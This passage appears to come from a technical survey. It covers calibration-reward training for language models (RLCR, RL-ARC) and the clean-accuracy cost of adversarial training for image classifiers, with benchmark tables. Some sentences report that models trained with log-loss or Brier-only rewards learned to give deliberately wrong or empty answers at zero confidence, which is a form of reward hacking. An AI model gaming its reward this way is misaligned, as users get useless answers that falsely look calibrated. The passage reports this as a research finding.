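Qwen2.5-7B was badly overconfident even before reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with the GPT-4 charts because the two tests measure different things. The GPT-4 charts use the probabilities the model assigned to the answers A, B, C and D, whereas Damani and colleagues used a confidence number that the model wrote out. Learning to predict text can calibrate the probabilities a model assigns to words without teaching it to write an accurate estimate of its own confidence.

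### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues propose a different reward, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

$$R = z - (q-z)^2,$$

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10%, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses only 0.01.

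If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the model states the answer's true chance of being right (q = p), and that maximum is p². Since p² increases with p, the answer most likely to be right still earns the most. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. A perfectly trained model would therefore lose no accuracy under this reward.

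RLCR is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. Multiplying the penalised score by 1 − t, where t is the confidence threshold, gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2, which is exactly half the RLCR reward. In effect, RLCR trains the model for every threshold at once. The model always gives its best guess, and the user decides later which confidences are high enough to act on.

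The correctness term is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Replacing the Brier score with log loss also causes trouble, even with the correctness term. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness minus log loss | Brier score only |
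|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

With log loss, an honest answer scores below zero on average unless its chance of being right is above about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero, so the model does better on hard questions by giving one. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to 5 would lower the cut-off to about 2%, but no finite reward would remove it, because log loss has no upper limit.

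Damani and colleagues compared log loss and the Brier score on a toy problem, in which a model sees up to five draws from a set of five options and predicts the next draw. The instructions also allow an invalid answer, −1, with zero confidence. The model trained with log loss gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were both zero. The model trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

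On HotpotQA, by contrast, the model trained with log loss kept answering and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. One likely reason is that nobody had suggested a way to give up, so the model would have had to discover that deliberately wrong answers were rewarded. Training with the Brier score alone did cause a collapse on HotpotQA. The model's accuracy fell from 63.0% to zero as it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

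### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning in four experiments by Damani and colleagues. OLMo-2 is an open model from another family, and Qwen3 is a newer generation of Qwen. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Model and training task | Accuracy, trained task | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | −0.9 | 0.37 to 0.03 | +2.3 | 0.46 to 0.21 |
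| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | −0.2 | 0.26 to 0.10 | −1.6 | 0.49 to 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | −0.4 | 0.38 to 0.09 | −1.5 | 0.48 to 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | −0.9 | 0.36 to 0.23 | +0.1 | 0.29 to 0.17 |

RLCR improved calibration in every comparison. On the task used for training, it was slightly less accurate each time, though each loss is small enough to be due to chance. On other tasks, accuracy rose in two cases and fell in two, and the expected calibration error (ECE) stayed near 0.2, which is still high.

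The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 overstates what RLCR achieved on HotpotQA. The ordinary model could have got an ECE near zero by stating 63% confidence on every question. Its Brier score would then have been 0.23, against RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's advantage is that its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary model.

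A model's confidence in its answers can be used to improve accuracy when it answers the same question several times. Suppose two attempts give Paris with 30% confidence and a third gives Lyon with 80%. Paris wins a simple vote, but Lyon wins if each vote is weighted by confidence. Across seven sets of questions, Damani and colleagues found that weighted voting was more accurate than simple voting.

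RLCR also takes more computing time, because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence. On HotpotQA, its output averaged 249 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 92 for the ordinary model. Without the analysis, the output fell to 113 tokens, accuracy was 61.7%, and the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

One variant lost much more accuracy. Before training the model on mathematics, Damani and colleagues gave it 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model. Its accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% under ordinary training. They read the outputs and found that the model often worked out the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. An instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit the model picked up in training, not from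 a conflict between accuracy and calibration.

They also tried rewarding abstention, giving 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This creates the same incentives as the penalty proposed by Kalai and colleagues at t = 0.5. When told not to abstain, the model got 62.1% on HotpotQA, the same as RLCR, but its ECE was 0.31. This reward only teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. Since the test measured stated confidence, it doesn't show how well the model chose when to abstain.

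### RL-ARC

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) report larger accuracy losses from RLCR and propose a method that they say avoids "substantially" sacrificing accuracy. Their model states two confidences, one in its answer (q) and one in the reasoning behind it (r). They start from the RLCR reward and, when the answer is right, subtract 0.4(q − r)² to discourage high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning. When the answer is wrong, they subtract 0.15r² to discourage confidence in the reasoning that led to it.

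With these penalties, stating the exact probability that an answer is right no longer earns the highest expected reward. If that probability is 50%, the model does best by stating about 47%. Giving the most likely answer still earns the most, so in theory RL-ARC should not reduce accuracy either. The slight push towards underconfidence may help to offset the overconfidence that remains after training, as label smoothing does in image models.

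Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics with each method. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, with the ECE in brackets. The Llama model had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

| Model | Ordinary training | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% (0.40) | 54.8% (0.22) | 56.5% (0.18) |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% (0.32) | 66.0% (0.16) | 66.1% (0.15) |
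| Llama-8B | 59.5% (0.35) | 52.1% (0.29) | 56.7% (0.25) |

RLCR lost between 0.6 and 7.4 points, and RL-ARC lost between 0.3 and 2.8. But these averages weight every benchmark equally, even though some are tiny. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the effect of this weighting.

| Benchmark | Problems | Ordinary training | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Big-Math | 1,000 | 67% | 66% | 67% |
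| MATH-500 | 500 | 64% | 57% | 58% |
| AMC23 | 40 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| AIME24 | 30 | 10% | 7% | 13% |

RL-ARC solved four AIME24 problems and RLCR solved two. That two-problem difference accounts for 1.3 of the 1.7 points by which RL-ARC leads on average. It also offsets RL-ARC's six-point loss on MATH-500, which is about 30 problems and much harder to attribute to chance. If every problem counts equally, all three methods score about 75%.

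The Llama results support RL-ARC better. Most of RLCR's 7.4-point loss comes from ten problems on the 40-problem AMC23, but RLCR also did worse on the larger benchmarks. With every problem counted equally, RLCR lost almost three points and RL-ARC lost almost nothing.

Lee and Lee also varied the size of the two penalties on Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy on mathematics ranged from 54.1% to 57.6%, with no clear pattern as the penalties grew. That range runs from below the accuracy of RLCR to above that of ordinary training, so a difference of one or two points between methods may be weak evidence that one is better.

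Outside mathematics, the calibrated methods often scored higher than ordinary training. Qwen3-8B averaged 47.2% on six other sets of questions after ordinary training, 51.0% after RLCR and 51.6% after RL-ARC. Both methods also beat ordinary training on the Llama model, but neither did on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why the theorem does not settle the matter

The proof that RLCR preserves accuracy compares the rewards for different answers, assuming the model has the correct probability that each is right. In real training, the model has to find good answers by trial and error in a limited number of attempts, and the reward affects what it learns along the way.

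When a model states confidence q, RLCR gives a right answer a reward 2q higher than a wrong one. Under ordinary training the difference is always 1. At 90% confidence, RLCR's difference is 1.8, which pushes the model strongly towards right answers, but at 10% it is only 0.2. RLCR may therefore teach the model less about hard questions, where it has the most to learn, and a model that loses confidence early in training may improve more slowly on them. This effect may explain the losses on MATH-500, but neither Damani and colleagues nor Lee and Lee isolated it.

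Training also adjusts the same weights for both answers and stated confidence, so an update that improves the confidence can interfere with the answers. A new output format can also interfere with them. The theorem does not cover questions unlike those in training, for which the model has received no reward.

### Training confidence separately

Engineers can avoid these risks by keeping the ordinary model and training a second one to predict whether each answer is right. Damani and colleagues tested this with a second model of the same size. On HotpotQA, this approach kept the ordinary model's 63.0% accuracy and had an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for RLCR. On other tasks, its ECE was 0.24, close to RLCR's 0.21, but RLCR was better at ranking its answers and needed only one model.

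Lee and Lee got a similar result with a separate confidence estimator. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, the estimator had about the same ECE as RLCR (0.21 against RLCR's 0.22) and ranked the answers better, with no loss of accuracy. On other tasks, both methods' rankings were close to chance.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, add a small set of trained weights to Qwen2.5-7B instead of using a second full-sized model. An engineer can switch these weights on after the model has finished its answer.

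1. They have the original model answer each training question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning.
2. They use Platt scaling on separate labelled data to convert this measure into a probability that the answer is wrong.
3. They reward the model for stating a number close to that probability.

On factual questions like those in training, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.07. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which were not in the training, it fell from 0.32 to 0.03. When Jenane and colleagues instead rewarded the stated confidence with the Brier score alone, the model ranked answers just as well, but its ECE on GSM8K was 0.33, no better than at the start. This may be because a single right-or-wrong result is a noisier target than the spread of several answers.

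They tested only one model, and collecting several answers to every training question takes computing time. After training, however, the model needs to answer each question only once. Its accuracy stays the same by design, as long as the extra weights are turned off while it answers.

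## The accuracy cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to answer correctly even when an attacker has slightly altered the input, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, a given network typically loses about ten percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable, and published estimates of its size vary widely because they use different reference models.

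### Training on the worst small change

The standard test on CIFAR-10 allows an attacker to change each colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which researchers write as 8/255 or 0.031. People can rarely tell the altered image from the original. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained an ordinary ResNet-18 that classified 95.1% of the unaltered test images correctly and none of the altered ones.

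Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Bigr]$$

Here x is an image, y is its label, δ is the change, ε is the limit on the change, θ is the model's weights and L is the loss, usually cross-entropy. Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large network, so the training program approximates it.

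1. It moves each image in a batch by a tiny random amount.
2. It works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, moves the value a small step in that direction, and pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. It repeats this step, often ten times.
3. It updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, then goes on to the next batch.

The second step searches using projected gradient descent (PGD), which testers also use to attack finished models. Repeating this search slows training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

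### TRADES and the weight on robustness

An attacker can make a model fail on an image in two ways. The model may already be wrong about the unaltered image, or it may be right but close enough to changing its answer that a small alteration is sufficient. Zhang and colleagues call the second kind boundary error, so that

$$\text{robust error} = \text{ordinary error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

One adversarially trained model had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It misclassified 15.1% of the unaltered images, and the attack caused it to misclassify another 28.3%.

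Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

$$L\bigl(f(x),\,y\bigr) \;+\; \beta \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f(x),\,f(x')\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second compares the model's output f(x) on the original image with its output f(x′) on an altered copy, and is large when a small change to the image can alter the output a lot. The weight β (1/λ in the paper) sets how much the second term counts. An engineer has to find a suitable weight by trial and error, unless a constrained method such as DALE adjusts it during training.

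Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of weights.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by one point and lowered clean accuracy by two. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, increasing the weight over the same range raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

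They also compared TRADES with plain adversarial training on a larger network, for which they give the accuracy after ordinary training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | not reported | – |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 47.0% | 8.0 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% | 6.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 10.4 |

With a weight of 1, TRADES was more robust than plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher.

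These robust accuracies depend on the attack. Nobody can try every allowed change, so testers run a particular attack, and the measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Under one attack in the same study, the β = 1 model scored 84.0% and the β = 6 model 81.2%. Under a much longer PGD search, they scored 48.9% and 56.4%, so the weaker attack had put them in the wrong order. Robust accuracies from different attacks are not comparable. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

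### An example in which the goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an example in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise. Suppose p is 95%.
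- Each of d weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. The weak features are independent of each other.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy should therefore rely mainly on the weak features.

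An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can reverse the sign of every weak feature's mean. Subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of a positive input changes its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, the mean for a negative input. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same change barely affects the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

The theorem states that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

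$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker whose limit is at least 2η. For p = 95%, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

Counting 10,000 typical inputs shows where the 19% comes from. The strong feature is right on 9,500 of them and wrong on 500. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors in total, so it must get at least 400 of those 500 right, which requires following the weak features at least 80% of the time when they disagree with the strong one. The attacker then reverses the weak features on the other 9,500 inputs, which now look just like the original 500. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, but they are now wrong, so it gets at most 1,900 of the 9,500 right. If it reaches that limit, all 100 of its original errors were on the first 500 inputs, so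 it makes no errors when the features all agree on the right answer. Under attack, the features of those 500 all agree on the wrong answer, so the classifier gets all 500 wrong and is right on only 1,900 of the 10,000 inputs.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the results in the last row. In this example, full robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points. More training data would not help, because the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from the features themselves.

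A linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, shows why adversarial training loses those five points. A weak feature with weight w adds 0.03w on average to the score for the right class, but the attacker can subtract 0.06w. On the worst allowed input, each weak feature therefore lowers the score by 0.03w on average, so adversarial training sets its weight to zero. The strong feature adds 0.9w on average and loses only 0.06w, so adversarial training keeps it. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST, where a robust linear classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold, while an ordinary one used them.

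The conflict would disappear if the strong feature were always right. The theorem therefore shows that robustness can reduce accuracy, but not that it must do so for photographs or medical scans. The effect on these images depends on whether they contain features that are both reliable and hard to alter.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

Robustness must reduce accuracy if images from different classes are so similar that an attacker can turn one into the other. Zhang and colleagues give the simple example of a line divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always predicts the same class is 50% accurate on both unaltered and attacked points.

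Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real images are that close. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, and looked for the closest pair with different labels.

| Dataset | Closest test and training pair | Closest pair in training set | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
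| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, the closest two images from different classes are more than twice the attack limit apart, so attacks within that limit cannot turn images from two classes into the same image.

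They then prove that if images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and gives the same answer after any change smaller than r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change smaller than r, the image is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so it is assigned to the same class. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on the size of an attack.

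This does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. In their example, the weak features of the two classes overlap, so the classes lack the gap that the proof requires. If the measured gaps hold for images in general, CIFAR-10 differs from that example, and its images contain enough information for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

The proof does not show that such a classifier can be trained, because it constructs the classifier from every possible image of every class, whereas a real one has to learn from a sample. If someone gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, nearly all differently labelled images would still be far apart, but no model could learn to predict the labels of new images. Separation therefore removes one reason to think the loss is inevitable, but does not show how to avoid it. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to current training methods.

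### Limited data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes part of the accuracy loss to limited data. Adversarial training constrains the model's answers in a small region around each training image. With too few images, a model can satisfy these constraints and become less accurate elsewhere, even if another model would be accurate and robust everywhere.

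The proposed remedy is robust self-training, which uses extra images without labels.

1. An engineer trains an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. That model labels the extra images.
3. A new model learns to match the true labels on the first set and the ordinary model's answers on the second, and to keep its answers when an attacker alters the images.

The extra images keep the new model close to the accurate one in regions without labelled examples. TRADES suits this approach because its robustness term doesn't use labels.

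Yang and colleagues also found that adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training all produced models that did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout to TRADES and robust self-training narrowed the gap and improved both clean and robust accuracy on test images. Some of the accuracy loss therefore comes from overfitting, which better training can reduce.

However, more data does not always shrink the accuracy loss. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small samples, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, particularly on MNIST, because the altered images acted as extra training examples. As the samples grew, the ordinary models improved faster and overtook the robust ones. These findings neither show nor rule out that the loss would shrink with far more data than the usual datasets contain.

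### The same network with and without adversarial training

The most direct way to measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy is to train one network with and without it on the same data. Hou and Liu did this with ResNet-18, using several attack limits during training. The robust accuracies below are all for a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, whatever the training limit.

| Training limit | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, clean |
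|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 20.5% | 69.8% | 60.2% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 28.7% | 66.1% | 58.2% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 36.6% | 61.1% | 55.4% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% | 55.6% | 51.5% |

Adversarial training at the standard limit reduced clean accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 and nine on Tiny-ImageNet. Training against smaller changes reduces it much less. With a limit of 1/255, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by two points, and accuracy under attacks of that size rose from 57.9% to 86.8%. Setting the limit higher than the realistic threat therefore sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily.

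Larger networks lose similar amounts. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, started from a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 85.0% and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 41.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 22 points on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the drop on Tiny-ImageNet was far larger than ResNet-18's. This is probably because ImageNet pretraining had already helped the ordinary model on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of the same dataset, and adversarial training destroyed part of that benefit. Their own method updates only about 5% of the weights, which saves memory but does not reduce the loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy was 82.6%, with 41.6% under AutoAttack.

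### VanillaBench

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy without saying how accurate the model would have been after ordinary training. In *VanillaBench* (2026), Bunzel tries to fill this gap for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. He subtracts the accuracy of several ordinary models from each robust model's clean accuracy. The references include:

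- the most accurate ordinary model on the Papers with Code leaderboard for the same dataset;
- the median of that leaderboard, and the median of its top ten;
- the most accurate ordinary model published by the end of the robust model's publication year;
- an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

The table gives average clean accuracy, average robust accuracy, and how many points the robust models trail each reference by on average. In the second row, the attack limit applies to the overall size of the change rather than to each colour value, and the attack is weaker.

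| Dataset and limit | Models | Clean | Robust | Behind best | Behind median | Behind same-year best | Behind matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, overall size 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 17.8 | 8.5 |

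The top-ten median gives gaps of 11.8, 7.5, 27.2 and 16.7 points. (Some figure captions in the paper contradict its tables. These numbers are from the tables.)

The most robust models do better than the average, though they still trail the best ordinary ones.

| Dataset and limit | Clean | Robust | Behind best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, overall size 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 |
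| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 21.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 12.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model has higher clean and robust accuracy than the average model. A leaderboard average is therefore a poor guide to the smallest accuracy loss an engineer could achieve today. The averages include models from as early as 2018, and their developers were mostly competing on robust accuracy.

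### Why the reference changes the answer

On ImageNet, the average robust model is 17.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, CoCa (91.0%), and 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture (about 81.6% on average). The 9.4-point difference between CoCa and the matched ordinary models comes from CoCa's design and training, not from adversarial training.

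The matched comparison is the relevant one for a company that already runs a ResNet-50 and wants to know how adversarial training would change that model's accuracy. A company that could deploy CoCa but chose a typical robust model instead would lose about 18 points of accuracy. Matching models by year hardly changes the result, because the best ordinary models came out early and remained the best.

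The matched comparison also has weaknesses. Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 models, but only 90 to exactly the same architecture. For the other 94 he used a related network, or proxy. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, so the 8.5-point figure is the most trustworthy of the four. Restricting the other rows to exact matches gives the following:

| Dataset and limit | All matches | Exact matches only | Exact matches |
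|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 41 of 98 models |
| CIFAR-10, overall size 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 9 of 20 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 10 of 38 |

The proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10 but a large one on CIFAR-100, where at least one looks like a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and is listed as 20.21 points behind its proxy, so the proxy's accuracy must be 95.34%. The paper gives the same figure for that proxy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. A similar ordinary network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would put the robust model 5.6 points behind. Any other CIFAR-100 model with this proxy would have the same problem, so the 17.5-point average is probably too high. The 14.0-point average avoids the error but covers only ten models.

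Other choices make the loss look too small. About a quarter of the robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on CIFAR-100 used extra training data, while many of the matched ordinary models did not. The same data might have made the ordinary models more accurate too. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from an older training recipe, although newer recipes give higher accuracy. Two versions of ResNet-50 in the studies of prediction sets reached 76.1% and 80.8%, so the choice of recipe can change the apparent loss by almost five points.

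The filter for extra data also seems unreliable. CoCa was trained on a large outside collection of images and text, but its 91.0% is the best ImageNet accuracy even when the comparison excludes models with extra data.

Bunzel, the only author, matched the architectures by hand and took the accuracies from published sources without retraining any models. He lists most of these limitations and recommends training the missing ordinary models under one procedure. Until somebody does, VanillaBench is good evidence that robust models are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, but weaker evidence of how much of the difference adversarial training causes. Controlled experiments such as Hou and Liu's are better evidence of that, though they cover fewer networks.

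### Recent attempts to reduce the cost

Several recent methods improve on adversarial training, mostly by small amounts. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can cause it to misclassify with a tenth of the usual change. Making smaller changes to these images during training hardly affected robustness, and choosing a suitable size improved clean accuracy. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller changes for these images. It also adds a loss term that makes the model's output vary smoothly between altered copies of the same image.

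The table shows their results for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. Cons-AT is an earlier method that encourages consistent outputs on altered copies of the same input.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | Robust | CIFAR-100, clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 55.4% | 24.5% |
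| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 47.7% | 58.5% | 25.4% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% | 58.5% | 25.7% |

RAAT gains up to two points over plain adversarial training, but its lead over Cons-AT is about as large as the variation between runs. These tables don't include a ResNet-18 with ordinary training for comparison. Hou and Liu's ordinary ResNet-18 reached 95.1% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that RAAT still loses about 11 points, although the two studies trained their networks differently.

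Wang and Liu (2025) present a related method, RPAT, in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*. It trains the model so that its output changes in proportion to the size of the alteration. *Robust Alignment* compares RPAT with RAAT on another small network. On CIFAR-10, RPAT reached 82.3% clean and 50.8% robust accuracy, while the best version of RAAT reached 82.8% and 51.7%.

Hou and Liu report a much larger improvement with their Threat Conditional Network (TCN), which takes the attack limit as an extra input and uses it to adjust the signals inside the network. During training, the limit varies from batch to batch or image to image, with extra weight on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a TCN based on ResNet-18 reached 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 84.1% and 43.1% for adversarial training. The loss of clean accuracy relative to the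 ordinary network therefore appears to fall from 11 points to just over one.

However, the two TCN figures come from different settings. The network had 93.9% accuracy when set for no attack and 45.2% when set for changes of up to 8/255. In deployment, the setting has to be chosen before anyone knows whether an image has been altered, so a system that always uses the same setting can't achieve both figures. The method is most useful when the source of an image indicates the threat, for example when a hospital trusts its own scanners more than files that patients upload.

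The results are also less favourable on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a TCN based on a larger network had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training (68.5% against 59.8%) but lower robust accuracy (21.8% against 39.6%).

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Instead of looking for one model that does everything, an engineer can run a robust classifier and an ordinary one on every image and mix their probabilities:

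$$p_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{robust}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Suppose α, the weight on the robust classifier, is 0.6. An attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the ordinary classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1, while the robust classifier still gives "cat" 0.9. The mixture gives "cat" 0.54 and "dog" 0.46, so it classifies the photograph correctly. On an unaltered photograph of another cat, the robust classifier wrongly gives "dog" 0.55, but the ordinary one gives "cat" 0.95. The mixture gives "cat" 0.65, which is again correct.

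The ordinary classifier can overturn the robust one only when the robust one has low confidence, specifically when the probability of its top class exceeds that of the next by no more than (1 − α)/α, which is two-thirds here. This reduces robust accuracy somewhat. If the robust classifier gives "cat" only 0.6 on an altered image and the attacker has made the ordinary one assign all its probability to "dog", the mixture answers "dog", although the robust classifier alone would have been right.

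MixedNUTS (Bai et al., 2024) uses a nonlinear version of this idea and needs no further training of either classifier. Its clean accuracy of 95.2% is the highest of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in VanillaBench, but is 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary model. The most robust model on the same list has a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

The smallest gap to a matched architecture in that group is 0.11 points, and the arithmetic suggests that it also belongs to MixedNUTS. This gap may understate the accuracy lost to robustness, because MixedNUTS contains an ordinary classifier that may be considerably more accurate than the proxy. A fair comparison would use that classifier alone as the reference and would also include computing time, since the system runs both its ordinary and its robust classifier on every image.

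## Accuracy and calibration when conditions change

A model trained on one hospital's scans may later be used on scans from another, where the equipment and patients differ, and its accuracy usually drops. However, models that do better on familiar data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data, usually do better on shifted data too. Calibration carries over less reliably, because a temperature setting chosen to suit familiar data often leaves a model overconfident on shifted data.

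### How natural shift differs from an attack

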